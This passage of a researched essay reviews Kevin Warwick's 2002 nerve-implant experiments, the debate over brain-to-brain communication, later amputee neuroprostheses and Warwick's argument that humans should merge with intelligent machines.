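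In a paper on the social effects of thought communication, Cerqui and Warwick wrote that repeating the experiment between two brains appeared "straightforward enough", and saw a realistic prospect of thought communication within a decade. Sending one pulse from brain to brain may be fairly straightforward, but to send a thought, the equipment would have to find it in one brain and then produce it in another.

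John Chapin, a neuroscientist who had steered rats by stimulating their brains, told Selim and Drinkell that this was "effectively impossible". Simple movements depend on a fairly small area, the motor cortex, but abstract thought and emotion involve activity throughout the brain, and an array a few millimetres across would miss most of it.

Warwick replied that it might be "extremely difficult" but he could not see how anyone could call it impossible. Researchers already knew that stimulating certain areas could produce fear or anger, and he thought they might one day record such signals and play them back. He added that the brain is very good at adapting to new information and that few people had foreseen the internet 20 years earlier.

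The first part of this reply is partly convincing. If stimulation can cause fear, a device that detected fear in one person could trigger it in another. But the second person would not know what they were afraid of, and most of what people want to tell each other is more specific than that. The brain's adaptability is a better argument for learned codes, such as the one used with the cap, than for playing back thoughts. Two people's brains do not store the same idea in the same pattern of cells, so a recording from one would need translating before it meant anything to the other. The internet's success shows that sceptics can be wrong, but enthusiasts can be wrong too.

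Chapin's argument was about what electrodes could reach, and better equipment might weaken it. The 2002 link was not an attempt to read thoughts, so it gave little support to either Chapin or Warwick.

### Later links between people

In May 2009 Christopher James of the University of Southampton tried to connect two people without using the nerves of the arm. The university's *Communicating person to person through the power of thought alone* (2009) credited Warwick with the earlier link between nervous systems but called the new one "true brain to brain interfacing". The sender imagined moving the left arm for a zero and the right arm for a one. According to IEEE Region 8's *B2B*, two channels of electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through scalp electrodes, detected the difference. The digits were sent over the internet to a second computer, which flashed a lamp at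 one of two frequencies in front of the receiver.

The receiver could not consciously tell the two frequencies apart, but electrodes over the visual part of the receiver's brain detected the difference, and a computer used it to work out the digit. The Southampton experiment improved on Warwick's in sending, because no hand had to move, but was worse in receiving. The signal entered through the eyes, and the receiver did not know what the message was, whereas Warwick knew when Irena had closed her hand.

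Ruffini's own group dealt with both problems. In *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies* (2014), Grau, Ginhoux and colleagues used EEG on a sender in India and magnetic pulses on the heads of three blindfolded receivers in France. The pulses made the receivers see flashes of light that were not there, and the presence or absence of flashes encoded the words "hola" and "ciao". Tucker gives the accuracy as 85%. At five bits a letter, each word takes at least 20 signals.

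The closest later counterpart to the Warwicks' experiment, described in *Non-invasive transmission of sensorimotor information in humans* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2017), also used hand sensations. The sender imagined moving one hand, and the equipment aimed focused ultrasound at the part of the receiver's brain that handles sensation from the left or right hand. This bypassed both people's arms, but the message was still a choice between left and right.

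All these human experiments worked from outside the skull. *Human-to-human closed-loop control based on brain-to-brain interface and muscle-to-muscle interface* describes an experiment with electrodes implanted in two rats, in which recordings from one rat's motor cortex controlled the stimulation of the other's brain. Warwick favoured implants because they can record much finer detail than EEG, and Ruffini expected them to be more powerful for the same reason. Ruffini also saw that few people would agree to have one for this purpose.

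Later links between people changed the route of the signal more than the amount of information it carried. *BrainNet* (2018), which connected more than two people to solve a task together, notes that human brain-to-brain links had carried only one bit per round of communication since the first one. Irena Warwick could send the same amount by closing her hand or keeping it open.

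## What the experiment contributed, and the dispute over it

People who argued about the 2002 implant were often arguing about different questions: whether it was new, whether specialists could learn anything from it, or whether it supported Warwick's predictions about the future of humanity. Inman Harvey of Sussex University gave one of the harshest verdicts, telling Selim and Drinkell that he would call Warwick a charlatan, but since Warwick seemed to believe "his ridiculous predictions", he was "more of a buffoon". Harvey was criticising the predictions, so someone could agree with him and still want to know how the electrodes had performed.

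### Was it a first?

In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, Warwick described his implant as the first use of this type of array in a human. The claim is plausible, because New Scientist reported in March 2002 that researchers were using such arrays in animals, and specialists who later reviewed earlier work on human nerves named no previous case.

Warwick's name for the array, however, could easily mislead readers into thinking that later brain implants grew out of the one in his arm. In *Superhuman Enhancements via Implants* he called it the BrainGate, the name of a later system for recording from the brains of paralysed people. Selim and Drinkell reported in 2002 that John Donoghue's team at Brown University, which went on to develop that system, was already designing electrodes and training neurosurgeons to implant them.

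Researchers had been putting electrodes in or around human nerves for decades before Warwick's implant. Microneurography, the needle technique the team used on Irena, dates from the 1960s. By 1974, researchers had fitted amputees with a cuff-like electrode on what remained of the median nerve, and stimulation produced a few sensations in the missing hand.

Warwick was also not the first person with an implant that linked the nervous system to a computer. Philip Kennedy, who ran Neural Signals in Atlanta, had put simple electrodes in the brains of five patients by 2002. One of them, a 53-year-old who had had a stroke, learned to move a computer cursor before he died in May of that year, while Warwick still had the array in his arm. In a review of Warwick's book *I, Cyborg* for the *Independent*, Arthur (2002) preferred another precedent, a blind man who reported seeing "a little light" when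 researchers stimulated his optic nerve in 1995.

Warwick still has a narrower claim, as apparently the first healthy person to live for months with an array of many needles in a nerve and to use it both to record signals and to stimulate the nerve. He was first partly because few healthy people would risk a working hand and few surgeons would ask them to. Although it was difficult to tell where the recorded signals came from, using a healthy volunteer had one scientific advantage, because he could compare the artificial sensations with real ones in the same hand.

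### What specialists could learn from it

Eight days after the operation, Nick Donaldson, a bioengineer at University College London, told New Scientist that the project was "good for the entertainment industry" but would contribute nothing to neuroscience. He doubted that the team could do anything useful in a few weeks.

The experiments Warwick described to the magazine would have been neuroscience. He planned to move his fingers one at a time while the array recorded from motor fibres. The team would also touch or warm different points on his hand and record the response, then stimulate the nerve to see whether his fingers moved. These tests could have shown how fibres for different fingers and patches of skin are arranged within a human fascicle.

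In the abstract of their 2003 paper, Warwick and colleagues report no such map and no finger movement caused by stimulation, only the blindfolded grip, the New York trial, the wheelchair and the condition of the hand. Donaldson was therefore largely right about the neuroscience. But the paper's stated aim was to assess the array's usefulness, its compatibility with the body and how long it would keep working, which are engineering questions. The team did have results on these. Their array stayed in a human nerve for 96 days and carried signals both ways without measurable harm to the hand, though the tests could not rule out some loss of nerve fibres.

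Donaldson's predictions about patients were too pessimistic. He thought the approach would help only with limited damage, by monitoring and stimulating one or two neurons, but later arrays in amputees did far more. He also said no foreseeable technology would improve on the poor walking that electrical stimulation then allowed paralysed people. Electrodes over the spinal cord have since helped some paralysed people walk with support, but the array in Warwick's arm did not contribute to that success.

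Kennedy defended the experiment, telling Selim and Drinkell that others were doing more to advance the technology, but that in such a new field "any observation is important, especially on a human". He had an interest in the field's reputation because his company made brain implants, and he also knew better than almost anyone how few human observations there were.

His argument for doing the experiment is a good one, but the value of a rare observation depends on how fully the researchers record it. The next team to implant an array would have wanted to know how many electrodes still worked each week, how much current each one needed and where in the hand Warwick felt it. Another device controlled by the same signal would have been much less useful to them. Yet the team connected the robotic hand, the wheelchair, the jewellery and a group of small robots, all of which could run on one on-off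 signal. The robots behaved in a friendly way when Warwick closed his hand and aggressively when he opened it.

Warwick told Selim and Drinkell that his showmanship helped a neglected field, and that the field perhaps needed its own Dolly the Sheep to catch the public's imagination. He may have been right about the public, but the demonstrations left the team less time to map the nerve.

Publicity also came well before the evidence. Warwick's book *I, Cyborg* came out in August 2002, two months after surgeons removed the array. The paper in *Archives of Neurology*, a medical journal, followed in October 2003. For those 14 months, outsiders had to judge the experiment mainly from the book, lectures, press reports and a conference paper.

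Idiolect charged that the cyborg experiments were not peer reviewed. Its review is undated, so it is unclear whether it came before the October 2003 paper, which the University of Reading's record lists as refereed. The reviewer calls *I, Cyborg* new, and a visitor counter on the page starts on 5 February 2003, so the reviewer may have been writing early that year. In that case the charge was fair as far as journals were concerned. However, the page is in a web folder labelled January 2004, and by then the charge was three months out of date.

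Peer review did not end the dispute. Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist who had followed Warwick's work since 2004, told Scientific American that she had met engineers who "didn't think what he was doing was real science". Referees can check whether a paper's conclusions follow from its methods, but they cannot make up for having only one volunteer or settle whether the questions were worth asking.

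### Later implants in amputees

In their amputee study, *Restoration of motor control and proprioceptive and cutaneous sensation in humans*, Suzanne Wendelken and colleagues at the University of Utah credited the 2002 experiment with control over one degree of freedom and limited feedback in a person with an intact arm. They thought it unclear whether the approach would work in people who had lost a hand, because amputation changes the nerves in what remains of the arm.

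The Utah group's own work largely answered that doubt. *Restoring motor control and sensory feedback in people with upper extremity amputations* (2016) describes two amputees who each had one array implanted for 30 days, one in the median nerve and the other in the ulnar nerve, which serves the little finger and part of the ring finger. The first volunteer had lost his hand 31 years earlier, yet his nerve still carried usable commands. Stimulation through a single array produced more than 80 distinct sensations, each with its own place and quality. The researchers could distinguish 13 intended movements when they analysed the recordings afterwards, but only two in real time.

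For the 2017 study, Wendelken and colleagues put arrays in both nerves of two more amputees, for four weeks in one and five in the other. The second volunteer, who had lost both hands 16 years before, felt 131 sensations, including pressure, vibration and the movement of individual missing fingers, whereas Warwick had felt tingling. He could also independently control five movements of a virtual hand on a screen, one each for the thumb, three fingers and the wrist. In the test, he had to move one or more specified fingers, or the wrist, to a target and hold the position for a quarter of a second while keeping everything else still. He succeeded in 20 of 21 attempts, typically in about seven seconds.

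The other volunteer's results were more like Warwick's. The volunteer's arrays were in his lower arm, where electrical activity from nearby muscles masked much of the nerve activity, typically limiting him to one or two degrees of freedom. The Utah group evidently found it difficult to separate the two kinds of signal, even with many more electrodes to compare, although Warwick wrote in 2020 that they are so unlike each other that separating them is not very difficult.

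This volunteer also took part in the study's closed-loop test, which again used one degree of freedom. Without seeing the screen, he closed the virtual hand until he felt a sensation in his missing ring finger, then said whether the object was near or far. He was right in 41 of 47 trials, compared with about half expected from guessing. But he could have judged the distance from the effort in his forearm muscles, and the study had no trials without stimulation for comparison. The Reading team's test was better in this respect because it compared Warwick's grip with and without the force signals.

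The Utah results also help explain why Warwick took weeks to recognise the pulses. One of the amputees reported sensations in the first week, and neither needed long training. In *Superhuman Enhancements via Implants*, Warwick recalls that the team had only animal tests to guide it and needed a stronger current than those tests had used, so it probably spent part of those weeks finding the right pulses.

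The 2002 implant was in place for 96 days, compared with four or five weeks for the Utah implants. The recordings from the Utah volunteer with the best control were richest on day 13 and had almost disappeared by day 30. Wendelken and colleagues concluded that this ruled out recording with such arrays in a commercial prosthesis. Their result is compatible with Warwick's, because a single on-off command can still work after most electrodes are lost, but control of five separate movements cannot. In the volunteer whom the researchers tested weekly, the place or kind of sensation that most electrodes produced also changed from one week to the next. The group went on to run longer trials.

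Two prostheses that people have used for years do not use penetrating needles. *Self-contained neuromusculoskeletal arm prostheses* (Ortiz Catalan, Mastinu and Sassu, 2020) describes four people with above-elbow amputations whose artificial arms were anchored to the bone. Cuffs around the nerves supplied sensation, and electrodes sewn onto muscles picked up commands. Wires ran through the metal anchor, so the users needed no external equipment. The implants still worked after three to seven years in the three patients the researchers could follow, one of whom used his arm for rally driving and repairing cars.

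Those patients judged grip force from the pulse rate, as Warwick had. At first they could notice a 50% change in the rate, and after a month of daily use they could notice a change of about 30%. Warwick's yes-or-no detection test could not provide this kind of measurement.

The second prosthesis has no wires through the skin. *First-in-human implementation of a bidirectional somatosensory neuroprosthetic system with wireless communication* (2025) describes two men who had lost a hand. They received nerve cuffs and muscle electrodes connected to a unit in the chest, which communicated by radio. One man's system was still in use after more than two years and let him control three degrees of freedom. An infection led surgeons to remove the other man's after 15 weeks, slightly longer than Warwick kept his array.

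The wires were still unreliable when they no longer passed through the skin. Two of the first man's four internal leads stopped communicating after 22 weeks, and a second operation restored only one. The artificial sensation did not significantly improve his control in early trials, though he said it helped with everyday tasks. Still, for a hand used every day, a few stable sensations from a cuff are more useful than many from needles that keep moving.

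### Joining with machines

Warwick's broader argument predated the 2002 implant. He thought machines would become more intelligent than people, and that greater intelligence would give them control, as it gives humans control over other animals. People could not rely on programming the machines to obey or on switching them off, he argued, so they would have to connect their brains to machines to become more intelligent themselves. He told Salon (1999) that he was working on increasing human brainpower "with a view to maybe save the world". In a 2012 interview with R.H., *Cíborgs. Entrevista con Kevin Warwick*, he said he could see only a catastrophic outcome if intelligent machines acted independently of humans.

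*Cyborg off his Christmas tree* (Colton, 2000), written with the committee of Britain's largest AI society, compared such forecasts to astrology. That comparison is less convincing now that AI systems outperform people at many intellectual tasks. The idea that they might surpass us generally is no longer eccentric, though it does not follow that anyone needs an implant.

Critics usually replied that people already extend themselves with machines. Idiolect pointed to phones, calculators and the internet, and called the link between fingers and a keyboard "a thousand times more useful" than Warwick's chip. A failed phone is also much easier to replace than an implant.

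The philosopher Neil Levy developed this reply further in *Cyborgs-R-Us* (2004). Warwick called himself the first cyborg, but Levy wrote that "he's out by about 100,000 years". Following the philosopher Andy Clark, Levy argued that human intelligence has always depended on tools outside the skull. Written numerals let people do long division that they could not do in their heads. Even chimpanzees can solve harder matching problems once they have learned to use plastic tokens for "same" and "different". In Levy's view, we adapt to tools so easily that we rarely need to build them into our bodies. Binoculars can give someone infrared vision without surgery, and the performance artist Stelarc learned to write with a mechanical third hand that he controlled through sensors on his abdomen and legs.

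Levy also doubted Warwick's belief that language holds thought back. Warwick wanted to replace speech with direct links between brains, because words do not always represent an idea accurately. Levy suggested that a thought may be too confused to communicate until someone puts it into words.

Warwick answered the keyboard argument in his essay for BBVA OpenMind. He argued that any ordinary interface separates what a person wants from what the machine does, and takes mental effort to use. A direct connection to the nervous system would avoid this "sensorimotor bottleneck". He did not think scalp electrodes would be enough. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and Cybernetics* (2016), an extract from a longer essay, he dismissed the idea of people steering cars with a skullcap of electrodes as unrealistic. In 2020 he added that a brain that is part machine would have a different basis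 for its thoughts, which no external tool could provide.

People can think of a sentence faster than they can type it, but the 2002 implant did not avoid this bottleneck, because Warwick still had to move his hand to send a command. Even with an agreed code, the link with Irena would have been far slower than an ordinary typist, who manages about 200 letters a minute. Later devices could be faster, and an implant in the brain might bypass the hand altogether, but the experiment gave no evidence that a direct connection would be faster than a keyboard.

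*Superhuman Enhancements via Implants*, from August 2020, is Warwick's fullest recent statement of his broader view of human enhancement. He wrote that standing still "is not an option" because intelligent machines may take control if people reject enhancement. He listed six abilities that a linked brain might have: rapid arithmetic, instant access to the internet's knowledge, memories of things it never experienced, new senses, an understanding of many dimensions, and communication by thought. He called the list speculative to an extent and proposed testing it by experiment.

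The 2002 work bears on two of these, new senses and communication, but only weakly on the second, given the dispute over whether sending one pulse between two arms was a step towards telepathy. Some of the others rest on loose reasoning. Warwick suggested that superhumans who could understand hundreds of dimensions might travel through the universe "Star Trek style". The hundreds of dimensions in the data that computers handle are columns of numbers, and understanding them would not help anyone travel through space. Arthur found a similar error in *I, Cyborg*, where Warwick proposed sending signals into the nervous system that would feel like drinking bourbon. Alcohol works by changing the chemistry of the brain, which an array in the arm cannot imitate.

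The argument has a deeper problem as a plan for saving humanity. Warwick expected superhumans to treat ordinary people much as people treat animals, and wrote that the best an ordinary human could hope for might be to become a superhuman's pet. He had told Scientific American much the same, using cows as the comparison. For anyone without an implant, this is hardly better than being ruled by machines. Warwick admitted that he would be happy with it as long as he was a superhuman himself. His argument gives each person a reason to want an implant if others are getting them, but it does not show that people as a whole would be better off. It also leaves out the option of limiting what the machines can do, which he regarded as wishful thinking.

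Warwick hoped to have a brain implant by 2015. Charles Higgins, a neurobiologist and engineer at the University of Arizona, told Scientific American that Warwick might struggle to find a doctor willing to do it without a medical reason. In his 2020 article, the only implant experiments on himself that Warwick described were still those of 2002. Others with far more money behind them now hold a similar view. Vance's *LIFE* cover story, *The Merge*, reports that Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants, expects humans and machines to become one. Neuralink's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, used his implant to move a cursor. UCLH's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant* reports that the first person to receive one in Britain, in October 2025, had motor neurone disease, and that the trial he joined is for people who are paralysed.
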